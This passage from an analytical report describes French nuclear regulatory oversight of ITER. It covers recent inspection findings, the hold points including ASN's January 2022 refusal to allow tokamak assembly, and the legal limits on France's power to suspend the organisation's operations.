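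The ITER Organization says it answers every follow-up letter in writing, but ASNR undertook to publish only its own letter, and the organisation's reply to this letter does not appear to be public. An outsider can therefore see what the regulator asked for but cannot easily tell whether the answer satisfied it. Later inspections provide some evidence, because inspectors check earlier commitments. In October 2025, for example, they checked a sample of the commitments the organisation had made after earlier inspections of how it supervised contractors.

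### The inspections of 2025 and the regulator's verdict

ASNR made 34 requests after its five inspections in 2025, none of them marked as a priority.

| Date | Theme | Main concerns | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Supervision of outside contractors | Transfer of parts to a new contract holder in China; incomplete records | 6 |
| 15 May | General inspection | Effects of a new system on existing equipment and accident scenarios | 8 |
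| 7 August | Design and construction | Number of internal safety checks; design of a new building | 8 |
| 29 October (unannounced) | Supervision of outside contractors | Unfinished supervision arrangements; faulty pipes | 5 |
| 3 December | Design and construction | Suspected fraud over supports; tracking of deviations | 7 |

In its review of the year, ASNR concluded that the ITER Organization had not finished reorganising its safety work and still needed to improve the traceability of activities important for protection. It also found that the organisation was not adequately accounting for the effects of its many technical changes.

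The reorganisation began in October 2024 and gave operational units more responsibility for nuclear safety. French rules also require the operator to check a sample of safety-related work itself. According to ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 7 août 2025* (2025), the organisation had two inspectors for this task, who made about fifteen inspections a year. Activity was growing sharply on the site and among suppliers, and ASNR was not satisfied that so few checks were enough. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 29 octobre 2025* (2025) records that when ASNR inspectors returned unannounced in October 2025, the organisation was still setting up a network of staff to supervise contractors and had not finished documenting it.

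Traceability means that the records show who did a piece of work, to what requirement, and who checked it. In March 2025, inspectors found missing and incorrect signature dates in the records for pipework in the vessel's pressure-relief system. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 6 mars 2025* (2025) also describes a welding machine set to 200 amperes for a job with a limit of 143. The organisation had provisionally classed the error as minor. The contractor had struggled to find welding engineers, so ASNR asked the organisation to consider whether staffing had contributed to the error.

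These are small faults in a machine that is not due to use tritium until 2039. But some parts will be very hard to reach once the machine is radioactive, and the records may then be the best evidence of how well contractors built them.

The concern about technical changes stems largely from the switch to a tungsten inner wall. Because of the switch, the organisation now needs a boronisation system, which uses boron to trap oxygen in the vessel and reduce how much tungsten enters the plasma. In its *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 15 mai 2025* (2025), the regulator, ASNR, asked how boron dust might affect devices that remove hydrogen in the pressure-relief system. The test requirements for those devices mentioned beryllium and tungsten dust, and a prototype was about to be tested. The new wall also requires more plasma heating and a new building to house the equipment. In August, ASNR asked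 whether the organisation had allowed for local ground conditions when it set the earthquake standard for that building.

None of this amounts to a finding that ITER is unsafe. The inspectors look at samples, and each letter describes its examination as non-exhaustive. The results of three unannounced visits in 2026 were somewhat better. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 19 février 2026* (2026) reports a second suspected fraud (an apparently forged lifting plan for equipment outside the protected class) and cooling-system supports that a contractor seems to have made from an outdated drawing. In April and July, however, the regulator judged the work it examined broadly satisfactory.

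Records were still a problem in July. According to ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 30 juillet 2026* (2026), some deviation reports covered several faults at once and were hard for anyone outside the team concerned to follow. The letter also reports that the monitoring record for a weld on one of the neutral-beam vessels was missing, and that the chosen remedy was to redo the weld.

### Factories beyond the inspectors' reach

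French inspectors usually see ITER's components after they arrive, although many faults originate in factories abroad. Vacuum vessel sectors, for example, reached the site out of tolerance and needed years of repair. All ten of the regulator's inspections in 2024 and 2025 took place on the ITER site. It is unclear whether French inspectors visited foreign suppliers in earlier years.

Article 3 gives French inspectors no right to enter factories abroad. It covers the ITER Organization's own premises, but a factory in South Korea or China belongs to someone else, and French officials have no powers of their own there. They would need permission from the owner and probably from the local authorities. Inside France, the regulator can inspect the manufacturer directly. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 15 juin 2026* (2026), for example, follows an inspection of a Framatome factory and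 covers the manufacture of nuclear pressure equipment and the detection of irregularities.

Abroad, the ITER Organization does the checking as nuclear operator. It reports that in 2025 its safety inspectors examined an Italian company that helps to make the vacuum vessel sectors, an American supplier of cooling equipment and two Indian subcontractors. Between July and December, its quality auditors also audited all seven Members' agencies, the Chinese, American, Japanese and South Korean ones in their own countries and the Russian, European and Indian ones remotely. Most of the audits covered how the agencies control their suppliers and deal with faults, and several covered possible fraud.

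The Russian agency is the hardest case. The ITER Organization inspected it remotely in September 2024, then carried out a safety inspection and a quality audit in July 2025, also remotely. The agency is responsible for the vessel's upper ports and for the fast discharge units, which quickly draw energy out of the magnets when something goes wrong. The units for the largest set of magnets are classed as elements important for protection. French inspectors checked the earthquake qualification of their electronics in November 2024, but did so at the ITER site. A remote inspector can study documents and question staff, but depends on those staff to show the workshop as it is.

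The organisation's own inspectors found that designers and manufacturers were applying safety requirements satisfactorily overall in 2025, but called for better traceability and better plans for supervising contractors. ASNR noted some of the same weaknesses, and its criticisms are more credible because an operator has an interest in reporting favourably on its own supply chain.

ASNR can still learn something about a factory from its paperwork. In April 2026 its inspectors picked a cooling-system valve already installed at ITER and asked for its manufacturing and test records. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 23 avril 2026* (2026) reports that the same person was listed as the inspector on one document and as the operator on the test report for the same activity. The inspector had also signed that report several days after the operator, so it was hard to show that anyone had independently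 checked the readings. ASNR found the same pattern in several batches of valves.

This method works when false or careless records contradict each other, but it is much weaker against a consistent forgery. ASNR learned of both suspected frauds, one involving the supports and the other the lifting plan, because the ITER Organization reported them.

### What France gains from inspecting

Inspection gives France detailed knowledge of a project that belongs to seven Members. In March 2025 ASNR asked for a list of the main contracts involving protection-important equipment and work, naming each contractor and stating whether the ITER Organization or a Member's agency had placed the contract. The request had a safety purpose, since some contracts were being transferred. From the answer, the host would also learn how other governments had organised their share of the work.

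The Members, suppliers and local residents can read the published letters. In 2025 ASNR sent each letter between six and twenty days after the visit. Publication puts pressure on the organisation to correct its faults, but it also restrains the regulator, which would find it harder to justify a sudden refusal if its earlier letters had raised no serious concern.

The regulator can also use inspectors' findings when it decides on hold points, such as the one ASN addressed in its *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022). When ASNR decides whether to let the ITER Organization weld the vacuum vessel together, it will already know about the movement of the central column and the deviations in the sectors.

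During an inspection, French officials can ask for explanations, documents and corrective measures, but they cannot take over the work or choose the design. The organisation proposes the solution. The July 2026 inspection covered the vacuum pumping systems, which form part of the first confinement barrier. The organisation had not yet decided whether to keep the cryogenic pumps in the original design or use mechanical ones, and ASNR asked it to report its choice.

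## Hold points and the refusal of January 2022

After an inspection, the regulator can ask the ITER Organization to explain or correct something while construction continues. A hold point gives the regulator more power, because the organisation may not begin a particular step until the regulator agrees. The organisation has reached three hold points so far. ASN agreed to the first two steps, but in January 2022 it refused to let the organisation begin assembling the tokamak.

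### Why some steps need agreement in advance

A nuclear regulator assesses a design years before it judges the building. In between, designers revise their drawings, contractors make mistakes and parts arrive out of shape. *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022) presents hold points as a check on such changes. Gilles Perrier, then head of safety and quality at the ITER Organization, wrote that the organisation must show at each stage that its buildings and components match the approved design and meet the safety case as built.

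A hold point comes just before a step that is hard to reverse. Until contractors pour a concrete slab, engineers can add reinforcing steel to it. Once a building stands on the slab, they can do little except strengthen it from outside or put less weight on it. Crews can likewise move two vessel sectors apart in the pit before welding them, but afterward they would have to cut the joint and rebuild the edges on both sides.

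The timing also makes it easier for a regulator to refuse. A fault found before the step delays the operator and requires some new work. If the same fault is found afterwards, the regulator must either tolerate it or order the operator to tear out finished work.

### The slab and the neutral-beam cell

| Step | Requirement | Operator's request | ASN's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring the slab under the tokamak | 174-09 | 20 January 2014 | Agreed, 10 July 2014 |
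| Building the neutral-beam cell | 174-08 | Last supporting letter 25 February 2016 | Agreed, 6 July 2016 |
| Assembling the tokamak inside the cryostat | 174-07 | 1 February 2021 | Refused, 25 January 2022 |

The slab, or basemat, carries the whole Tokamak Complex, whose buildings weigh 400,000 tonnes according to the ITER Organization (2025). The hold point applied only to the central area, under the machine. Photographs in the ITER Organization's *ITER construction et fabrications* (2024) show that contractors poured the slab's first concrete on 11 December 2013, for the neighbouring diagnostics building. ASN agreed to the pour in the centre seven months later.

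ASN agreed, but with reservations. In ASN's *Notification de l'autorisation de coulage du béton de la zone du radier* (2014), its director-general, Jean-Christophe Niel, accepted that the organisation had supplied the demonstrations the resolution required. But the organisation had sent one essential piece of evidence, a check using a more representative model of the tokamak and its supports, only after the review had begun, and Niel told it not to do this again. He also wrote that the organisation's contractors kept making errors in their design studies because they had misunderstood the safety requirements, even after a 2013 inspection had raised the problem.

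His main reservation was about margins. The designers had added their safety margin at the end of the calculation, for example to the amount of reinforcing steel, instead of starting from heavier loads. ASN did not doubt that the supports were strong enough, but nobody could say how much more load they would take. Niel gave three reasons for wanting to know:

- Nobody had experience, at this scale, of the forces that a sudden loss of plasma control puts on the structure.
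- The rules for nuclear installations might become stricter.
- The experimental programme, planned for twenty years, existed only in outline and might change.

He therefore asked for a complete, self-contained file on the tokamak's supports that stated the margins, at least six months before tokamak assembly began. In effect, ASN allowed the pour and deferred an open question about the slab to a later hold point.

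The second agreement caused less trouble. The neutral-beam cell is a concrete room beside the tokamak, with one wall facing the open air. According to ASN's *Décision no CODEP-CLG-2016-025317 du président de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2016), the organisation showed that this wall would be 2.1 metres thick and unbroken, so the area outside would need no radiation controls. It also showed that the room would still confine radioactive material after a loss of vacuum followed by an explosion in the vessel. The injectors would hold at most 10 grams of tritium and 10 kilograms of radioactive dust.

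The commissioners signed the 2013 resolution together, but only ASN's president, or an official acting for him, signed each of these later decisions, including the 2022 refusal.

### Requirement 174-07

The third hold point covers the assembly of equipment inside the cryostat, the large steel vacuum chamber that surrounds the vessel and its magnets. As amended in 2015 and 2017, ASN's *Décision no 2013-DC-0379 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 12 novembre 2013* (2013) makes the start of this work "subject to the prior agreement of ASN". Assembly begins when crews install "the first item of tokamak equipment", such as the vacuum vessel, magnet coils, cooling systems or fuel pipes.

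The operator must send its file at least a year before it plans to start. The file has to cover:

- the vacuum vessel, including the risk of an explosion if air or water gets in, the reliability of ultrasonic weld inspection, and the consequences of a sudden rupture
- the design of all the components important for safety
- the dust that a plasma malfunction could create
- flooding from outside the site
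- the first six test modules for producing tritium inside the machine
- a strategy for proving that the tritium-removal systems work

### From the application to the refusal

The ITER Organization publicly celebrated the start of assembly before it asked for permission. On 26 and 27 May 2020, crews lowered the 1,250-tonne base of the cryostat into the pit. On 28 July, President Emmanuel Macron, speaking by video link from the Élysée Palace, welcomed leaders and ministers of the seven Members to the ceremony. The ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2020 sur la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (2024) describes installing the base as the start of the machine's assembly phase. Installing the base did not require ASN's agreement, because the hold point concerns equipment inside the cryostat and the base is part of the cryostat.

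The organisation applied on 1 February 2021. ASN acknowledged the request on 6 May and had one year from the application to examine it.

In April 2021 a crane moved the first of the ring-shaped coils, a 350-tonne magnet made in China, into the pit. World Nuclear News' *Assembly of ITER magnet system starts* reported that the coil went onto temporary supports. According to NEI Magazine, it could reach its final position only after the other coils around the vessel were in place. Requirement 174-07 lists coils, so a strict reader could say that assembly had begun. The organisation could answer that it had put the coil in the pit but not yet installed it. ASN did not mention the coil when it ruled on the application.

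Staff from ASN and experts from IRSN, the public institute that then advised it, met the organisation's teams many times during the review. On 25 January 2022, a week before the one-year period ended, ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, wrote to the Director-General. He said that ASN could not release the hold point by 1 February and that, as a result, "tokamak assembly cannot begin".

In the letter, Doroszczuk suggested a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, once the design of all the equipment around the vessel was stable. The organisation could then submit a new and complete file. In its report on 2022, ASN described the outcome more mildly, saying that the file had not enabled it to take a position on releasing the hold point.

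### The seven grounds

Doroszczuk gave seven reasons for the refusal, which ASN set out in a page of technical French. Four were about radiation, two about the building and one about the vessel.

The 2013 resolution requires the machine to be designed for a neutron fluence of 0.3 megawatt-years per square metre. Fluence is the total quantity of neutrons that crosses a surface over the machine's life, expressed here as the energy they carry. If every neutron had the full 14 million electronvolts from the fusion reaction, the limit would equal about 4 × 10²⁴ neutrons per square metre. The organisation's own forecast for the machine's operation exceeded the limit, but Doroszczuk did not say by how much.

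Radiation maps show the expected dose rate in each part of the installation. ASN found that the maps did not properly allow for the gradual activation of materials by neutrons. It also wanted cautious but realistic estimates of workers' doses in rooms next to the nuclear buildings, for each operating mode.

The organisation had not finished designing the shielding that would protect workers and the public. The shielding's weight affects the structure that holds up the tokamak, so the safety case had to account for that weight.

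The ITER Organization had told ASN of large uncertainties about the quantity of fission products that an accident could release. Fusion itself doesn't produce fission products, but a likely source is beryllium, the metal then planned for the inner wall, which usually contains traces of uranium that neutrons can split. The uncertainty affected estimates of radioactive releases and waste, the handling of dust, and the design of the ventilation and tritium-removal systems. ASN warned that changes to those systems could also add weight.

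The computer model of the concrete structure was outdated. It left out recent changes in the size and position of the masses the structure would carry, further changes that the other problems would require, and known defects such as the gaps between the slab and some of its anti-seismic bearings.

The organisation's structural calculations left out some load cases, the combinations of forces that engineers test a structure against on paper. It had not modelled the "hardened core" earthquake, an extreme level that French nuclear operators have had to consider since Fukushima. It had also omitted some combined loads, such as thermal stress together with the pressure from a complete release of the helium that cools the magnets.

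The first two vessel sectors on site had the wrong dimensions. ASN could not be sure that the planned methods for welding them and inspecting the welds would work.

The list of documents under requirement 174-07 includes only some of these subjects. It does not mention radiation maps, and the resolution requires detailed dose forecasts and the radiological zoning of the buildings only before a later phase of experiments with hydrogen and helium. But the list does include the design of all safety-important components, which is a broad category. ASN also had a reason to look at radiation early, because the ITER organisation could not know the final load on the slab until it knew how much shielding it needed.

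### From extra shielding to the slab

A simplified calculation shows how a radiation estimate can become a structural problem. Behind a shield of thickness *x*, the dose rate falls roughly as

*D* = *D*₀ e^(−*x*/*λ*)

where *D*₀ is the dose rate without the shield and *λ* depends on the material and the type of radiation. Each extra layer of the same thickness therefore cuts the dose by the same proportion. Suppose that new maps show twice the acceptable dose outside 1,000 square metres of wall, and that 10 cm of concrete halves it. (These figures are only illustrative.) The organisation would need another 100 cubic metres of concrete, weighing about 240 tonnes.

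The new shielding would add less than a tenth of one per cent to the complex's 400,000 tonnes, so its position matters more than its weight. According to *ITER Core Machine Assembly Progress*, by Reich, Navarro and Tai, the machine weighs about 23,000 tonnes and stands on 18 support bearings that pass the load to the slab. An even spread would put nearly 1,280 tonnes on each. If four bearings had to carry all the new shielding, each would take another 60 tonnes, an increase of almost 5 per cent. Reich and colleagues write that the load must stay evenly distributed throughout ITER's life.

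Under the slab is a separate set of bearings, which protects the buildings from earthquakes. The 2013 resolution requires these to withstand a pressure of 8 megapascals under normal loads, or roughly 800 tonnes on each square metre. They must also give the building a natural frequency of 0.6 hertz, which means that it would sway slowly, about once every 1.7 seconds, while the ground beneath it shook much faster. For a building on springs the frequency is approximately

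*f* = (1/2π) √(*k*/*m*)

where *k* is the stiffness of the bearings and *m* the mass above them. One per cent more mass lowers the frequency by about half a per cent. It also raises the force that the structure must resist for a given acceleration by one per cent.

Changes of this size may well fall within the margins, but the organisation had not shown what the margins were. Niel had asked for that information in 2014, and Doroszczuk cited the request in his letter. The gaps above some bearings made the margins harder to work out, because neighbouring bearings must carry the load of any bearing that does not touch the slab. ASN therefore wanted the organisation to check all the masses and loads against a finished design before filling the pit with heavy equipment.

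Doroszczuk also foresaw that the organisation might be unable to provide enough shielding to protect workers without overloading the building. He asked it, in that case, to propose a solution and explain how this would affect the machine's future operation. One obvious solution would be to produce fewer neutrons by running fewer or less powerful experiments. Article 14 of the ITER Agreement gives France no general say over the research programme, but a safety question about a concrete slab could still limit the research.

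### What the refusal covered

ASN and the ITER Organization described the scope of the refusal differently. Doroszczuk wrote that assembly of the tokamak could not begin. A month later, Perrier said in the organisation's newsletter that the organisation could not begin welding the first two vessel sectors together in the pit. On his reading, crews could continue preparing modules and lowering them into place.

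The wording of requirement 174-07 favours the stricter reading. It lists the vacuum vessel among the equipment whose placement marks the start of assembly, and a module contains a complete sector of the vessel. Doroszczuk also kept the two subjects apart in his letter. He stated that assembly could not begin, then urged the organisation to do nothing to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse, so that it could still repair them.

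Perrier's reading fits the purpose of a hold point better, because lowering a module does not join it to anything and crews can lift it out again. The organisation had already linked the hold point to welding in 2020, so it did not make up this reading as an excuse after the refusal.

The organisation acted on its own reading and lowered the first module into the pit in May 2022. ASN does not seem to have treated this as a breach. It mentioned the operation in its report on 2022 without objecting, although it did criticise there how the organisation had handled the defects in the sectors. ASNR has since adopted what amounts to the same distinction, noting in its report on 2025 that three sectors were already in the pit and that assembly of the vessel still needed its authorisation.

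The refusal stopped less work than its wording suggested, because the regulator let the organisation do the reversible work at its own risk. The regulator could have enforced its requirement in full, and the organisation would have had little legal ground for continuing.

The risk turned out to be real in July 2023, when crews had to take the module out again, which the designers of the assembly tools had not planned for. World Nuclear News' *ITER component removed for repairs* describes a lift of almost four days with more than a hundred defined steps, for which the organisation had to adapt its procedures and make extra guiding equipment. The crews succeeded, so the May 2022 operation was reversible, though not easily.

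### What delayed the machine

Several problems came together in 2022, and it would be easy to blame the regulator for all the lost time.

| Cause | Came to light | What it held up | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASN's refusal | January 2022 | Welding of the vessel | No announced release |
| Misshapen vessel sectors | By January 2022 | Use of the automatic welding tools | Repairs finished in September 2026 |
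| Cracked pipes on the thermal shields | 2022 | Use of the affected shields | Repairs finished in July 2026 |

The refusal had little immediate effect because the organisation had nothing ready to weld. In February 2022 it had finished one module but was months away from finishing the second. It told World Nuclear News that the decision had not affected the assembly schedule "to date" (*ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*). It planned to send ASN all the answers by the end of April and hoped ASN would release the hold point in time for welding. That was very optimistic, since Doroszczuk had asked for a stable design, a full review and a new file.

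#### The vessel sectors

Each sector is a D-shaped piece of double-walled steel that its manufacturer welds together from four segments. The welding slightly distorted the outer walls, but at several points the distortion exceeded the tolerance and changed the shape of the bevels, the sloping edges that the automatic tools would weld.

In February 2022 the ITER Organization expected to solve this by adjusting the robots' welding procedure, but it later decided to repair the sectors instead. Workers built up the edges with new weld metal and then machined them to the right shape. The organisation says that four sectors it had already received needed this work, and that two later ones were also repaired, partly at the factories. The repairs took three years.

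ASN's refusal may have contributed to the change of approach, since the last reason it gave was that the adjusted welding might not work. The public record does not show whether the refusal had this effect. By the end of 2022 the organisation had another reason to take the modules apart.

#### The thermal shields

That reason was the cracked coolant pipes welded to the surface of the thermal shields. The shields are silver-coated panels, 10 or 20 millimetres thick, that keep heat away from magnets operating at minus 269 degrees Celsius. The cracks came from stress corrosion, which occurs when metal under tension meets a corrosive substance, and the repair teams were concerned about chlorine residues.

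An Indian contractor, INOX-CVA, carried out the repairs from 2023. Besides replacing the pipes, its workers ground off about a tonne of silver coating to remove any remaining chlorine, then polished the panels so they would reflect heat again. The ITER Organization says the contractor finished ahead of schedule.

ASN did not mention the thermal shields in its seven grounds for refusal. The module in the pit contained one between the vessel sector and its magnet coils, so crews had to lift the module out and dismantle it to repair the shield. They would have had to do this even if ASN had approved the application.

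#### How much time the refusal cost

The refusal probably delayed the project very little between 2022 and 2026, since the repairs would have kept the organisation from welding anyway. ASN linked the further delay that the organisation announced at the end of 2022 to the defects in the sectors and shields. The covid-19 pandemic had already made the earlier target of first plasma in 2025 unrealistic.

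Even without the refusal, the organisation would probably have found the cracks before it welded two sectors together, because the second module was so far from ready. But the refusal might have saved time, since welding first would have meant reaching damaged shields around a joined piece of vessel.

The refusal left the organisation with more work to do on the safety case. Six of the seven grounds concerned calculations or unfinished designs, which workshop repairs could not fix. The organisation has since changed the design further and proposed a safety case in stages under its 2024 project plan.

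### Criticism of the project and the regulator

ASN was one of the project's sharper critics. In its report on 2022, it wrote that inspections had revealed "a lack of safety culture" in the handling of some manufacturing deviations, such as those in the vessel sectors. It also reminded the organisation to provide information openly, promptly and in full. The 2013 resolution already required the operator to take account of the project's international character when passing safety requirements down to the Members' agencies and their suppliers. The weakness was an old one, as ASN had also complained about contractors in 2014.

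The organisation replied calmly in public. Perrier called technical discussions and requests for information a normal part of licensing, especially for a first-of-its-kind machine, and wrote that the organisation took ASN's concerns very seriously. He reduced the seven grounds to three subjects: the slab, the radiation maps and the welding. His summary was fair but incomplete. He presented the remaining work as additional modelling and explanation, and did not mention that ASN wanted an external design review and a new application.

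Opponents of the project went further than ASN, which had questioned whether this installation was ready for assembly and took no position on whether fusion could ever be useful. *ITER : l'illusion de la fusion industrielle* ("the illusion of industrial fusion", 2023) is a special issue by GSIEN, a French group of scientists who publish independent information on nuclear energy. It includes an IRSN opinion on the radiation maps, dated 8 December 2021, and articles on the cracked pipes, radioactive waste, costs and delays.

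Criticism of the regulator was milder. Perrier pointed out that ITER was also the first facility of its kind for ASN, which could suggest that the regulator's inexperience caused some of the difficulty. That may be true of the radiation maps, where fusion raises unusual questions. It does not explain the objections about the building, because asking for a structural model with the current weights in it requires no experience of fusion.

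A different objection is that ASN itself let the organisation pour the slab in 2014 without knowing how much additional load the supports could take, and eight years later this was a central problem. Niel had partly answered this objection in advance by explaining that the missing figures did not cast doubt on the strength of the supports, and he had asked for a full account of the margins before assembly. But by then the slab was in place, so the organisation had fewer ways to respond if the margins were too small.

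GSIEN was concerned about the regulator's independence. The same issue discussed the planned merger of ASN with IRSN and warned of a return to the SCSIN, the central safety service that oversaw French nuclear installations from within a ministry in the 1970s and 1980s. The 2025 merger did not go that far, since the merged body, ASNR, remains an independent authority.

### The hold point in late 2026

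No agreement has yet replaced the refusal. As of early December 2026, neither the ITER Organization nor ASNR appears to have announced that the organisation has filed the application it planned for 2026, or that ASNR has decided on it. The regulator did agree in 2026 to an exemption from pressure-equipment rules, but that is a separate matter.

Physical work has moved faster than the licensing. Seven of the nine modules are in the pit. A temporary beam first holds up each vessel sector, spreading its weight between the concrete walls and a central column. Crews then transfer the weight to a permanent support underneath. They made the first transfer in May 2026 and had completed three by the end of August. During the third, the neighbouring sector moved only slightly and the one beyond it stayed still, which the ITER Organization took as a sign that it could start preparing to weld.

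The welding will be difficult. Twelve robots are to join the nine sectors without pulling the steel ring out of shape (Hochwarth, 2026, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*). The finished vessel will be 19.4 metres across and weigh about 5,200 tonnes before crews install the equipment inside it.

The organisation has dealt most visibly with the misshapen sectors, one of the seven grounds for the refusal. Replacing beryllium with tungsten on the inner wall should also reduce the uncertainty about fission products, if beryllium was their main source, but the change has forced the organisation to revise other parts of the design. ASNR has continued to monitor the foundations, and in March 2025 its inspectors checked how the lower slab was behaving as vessel assembly proceeded. ASNR does not appear to have published a finding that the organisation has resolved the objections about radiation, masses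 and missing load cases.

An updated preliminary safety report, which is to include new estimates of radioactive waste, is not due until 2027. ASNR may therefore have to consider the welding application before it has the full revised safety case, unless the organisation includes the necessary parts in the application. In 2022, ASN asked for a finished design before it would reconsider the question.

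The timetable has little slack. Under requirement 174-07, the organisation must submit the file at least a year before assembly starts. If it applied in December 2026 and ASNR took a full year to review the file, welding could not begin before December 2027, about six months after the last module is due in the pit. The organisation plans to finish assembling the core of the machine in spring 2033. Now that the major repairs are complete, a second refusal would delay the project much more directly than the first did.

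## The power to suspend operations and its limits

In January 2022, ASN refused to let the ITER Organization begin assembling the tokamak, which kept the organisation from starting the next stage of work. A suspension would go further, because French authorities would be ordering the organisation to stop a machine that was already running.

The two powers also put the burden on different sides. At a hold point the organisation has to persuade the regulator, whereas to suspend operations the French authorities must act first and identify a breach or a danger. But they can do so at any time, while hold points cover only steps the regulator listed in advance, and a serious fault could appear years after the last one.

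No French authority appears to have ordered a suspension at ITER. The machine has not yet produced a plasma, so there has been little operation to suspend. In its report on 2024, ASN counted three formal notices nationwide, two of them to basic nuclear installations, and listed no suspension of a facility. A suspension would be hard to keep secret. Under a 2007 decree, ministers who suspend an installation must publish the order, and the regulator must tell the prefect and the local information commission if it suspends one itself.

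### Article 12 of the Annex, step by step

France's power to suspend operations at ITER comes from Article 12 of the Annex to the Headquarters Agreement, which the Journal officiel de la République française published in 2008. The ordinary procedure has four steps:

1. The French authorities and the ITER Organization disagree about whether the organisation is complying with Article 14 of the ITER Agreement and with the Annex.
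2. The authorities notify the organisation of the corrective measures they consider necessary.
3. The two sides look for a solution within a set period.
4. If they find none, the authorities may take any protective measure, or impose it on the organisation. In an urgent case, they may order it to suspend the operation of its installations.

If there is a serious and imminent risk, the authorities can go straight to the last step.

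The text does not specify how long the set period should be or who sets it, though presumably the authorities do so in their notice. It also does not define urgency or limit how long a suspension may last. It refers throughout to "the French authorities", so the order could come from the independent regulator or from a minister.

When there is no urgency or imminent danger, the authorities must choose a measure short of full suspension, such as capping the plasma's power or forbidding new deliveries of tritium. The phrase "any protective measure" is probably also broad enough to cover stopping a construction job, which matters while ITER is still being built. But a protective measure is temporary by nature, and Article 12 gives France no clear basis for closing ITER permanently.

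Oddly, the procedure starts from a disagreement about compliance. An organisation that admitted a breach but lacked the money to correct it could therefore argue that there was no disagreement. An arbitrator would probably reject this argument, because it would leave France with less power over an admitted breach than over a disputed one.

### Which ordinary powers reach the ITER Organization

French law provides two ways to suspend an installation run by an ordinary operator such as EDF, the state-owned electricity company. The Conseil d’État's *N° 351986* (2013), a judgment by France's highest administrative court, quotes both in the wording then in force. If an installation presents serious risks, the minister responsible for nuclear safety can suspend it until they are removed. Except in an emergency, the minister must first hear the operator and ask for the regulator's opinion. If the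 risks are serious and imminent, the regulator can suspend the installation provisionally, but must inform the minister at once. The 2007 decree limited the regulator's suspension to three months.

That decree dates from 2 November 2007, five days before France and the ITER Organization signed the Headquarters Agreement. The two texts use almost the same test for immediate action. But the Annex contains no three-month limit, and it is unclear whether the limit would apply if the regulator relied on the Annex instead of the Environment Code.

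For less dangerous failures, the regulator first sends the operator a formal notice with a deadline. If the operator misses the deadline, the regulator can take stronger measures, only some of which would work against the ITER Organization.

| Power over a French operator | Does it reach the ITER Organization? |
|---|---|
| Formal notice | Yes, and Article 12 has its own equivalent |
| Order to deposit the cost of the work with a public accountant | Doubtful, as France could not seize the money |
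| Doing the work at the operator's expense | Partly, as France may take protective measures itself but could not force the organisation to repay it |
| Suspension | Yes, in urgent cases or if the risk is serious and imminent |
| Daily penalty of up to €15,000 | Doubtful, and France could not collect it |
| Fine of up to €10 million | Almost certainly not |
| Prosecution | Not of the organisation, or of its staff for official acts, without a waiver |

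The fine is the easiest of these to rule out. A separate committee of four senior judges decides on fines because, ASN explains, a fine is essentially a punishment, whereas the other measures force an operator to end a breach. A punishment is not a protective measure, so Article 12 gives no basis for one. A daily penalty is closer to the purpose of Article 12, but France could not collect it because the organisation is immune from execution.

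France loses little by this, because a long suspension would cost the Members far more than the daily penalty, even on old estimates of ITER's operating costs. A penalty of €15,000 a day comes to about €5.5 million a year. Claude Birraux (2008), who reported on the Headquarters Agreement to the National Assembly, put France's 7 per cent share of the operating costs at €365 million. That implies a total of about €5.2 billion, or €260 million a year over the twenty years of planned experiments. Much of this spending would continue while the machine stood idle.

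Article 12 contains few enforcement powers compared with the modern list because French law also had few when the negotiators wrote it. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale before the energy law of 2015, the government explained that formal notice was ASN's only tool short of suspending an installation. France has since given the regulator fines and other intermediate tools, but the Annex has not changed. New French requirements add to the organisation's duties under Article 14, but may not come with new means of enforcing them against it.

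### Immunity from administrative constraint

Article 12 of the Annex allows an order to switch off a reactor. Article 4(3) of the Headquarters Agreement appears to forbid such an order, because it makes the organisation immune from administrative constraint.

The conflict remains whichever language version is used. The Members' 2006 treaty on immunities, which ITER publishes in its original English, refers to "administrative or provisional judicial constraint", so "provisional" applies only to judicial constraint. Japan's foreign ministry translates it the same way. In the French text of the Headquarters Agreement, *provisoire* comes at the end of the phrase and could apply to both administrative and judicial constraint. Birraux read it that way and made the word plural. A suspension under Article 12 is both administrative and provisional, so the immunity would cover it on either reading.

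The organisation's lawyers could make a reasonable case for ignoring a suspension. Article 4(3) covers "any form" of constraint and allows waivers only in connection with road accidents and arbitration awards. The drafters could easily have added nuclear safety to that list.

But the better reading is that the organisation must obey a suspension order. If Article 4(3) blocked every suspension, part of Article 12 would have no effect, and lawyers generally avoid reading one clause of a treaty in a way that makes another meaningless. Article 16 supports this reading because it preserves the duty to comply with French safety law despite the immunities. Complying includes stopping when the competent authority lawfully orders it, so the organisation could not use its immunity as a reason to keep operating.

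On this reading, Article 4(3) still serves to protect the organisation fully in fields outside Article 14, such as tax. In the fields Article 14 covers, it may still prevent French officials from carrying out their own order by force. The Annex is ambiguous on this point because it allows the authorities to "take or impose" protective measures. Imposing a suspension means ordering one, but "take" suggests that officials could act themselves, for instance by shutting a valve. Article 3 would probably allow them to enter the site, since it presumes the Director-General's consent to inspections after the authorities find an anomaly. It is much less certain that they could touch the equipment once inside.

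The Members might also object that France and the organisation had no right to weaken the organisation's immunity between themselves, since the ITER Agreement of 2006, the Members' own treaty, grants the same immunity and has no annex on suspension. Article 22 of that treaty partly meets this objection. It allows a headquarters agreement to set out how the organisation cooperates with the host on safety and licensing, although suspension is more severe than what "cooperation" usually means. The Members had also accepted in the treaty that immunities would not affect the duty to obey these laws, and their Council had the power to approve the organisation's agreements with its host, so it would be hard for them to claim that Article 12 surprised them.

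No court or arbitral tribunal appears to have ruled on any of these questions.

### Checks on the French authorities

#### Consultation and arbitration

Article 11 of the Annex requires regular meetings between the two sides. If they disagree about the conclusions of an inspection, or about what the organisation has done to protect workers' health and safety or public health, they must do everything they can to settle the disagreement in those meetings before starting formal dispute proceedings. Although this rule delays arbitration, it does not expressly require protective measures to wait.

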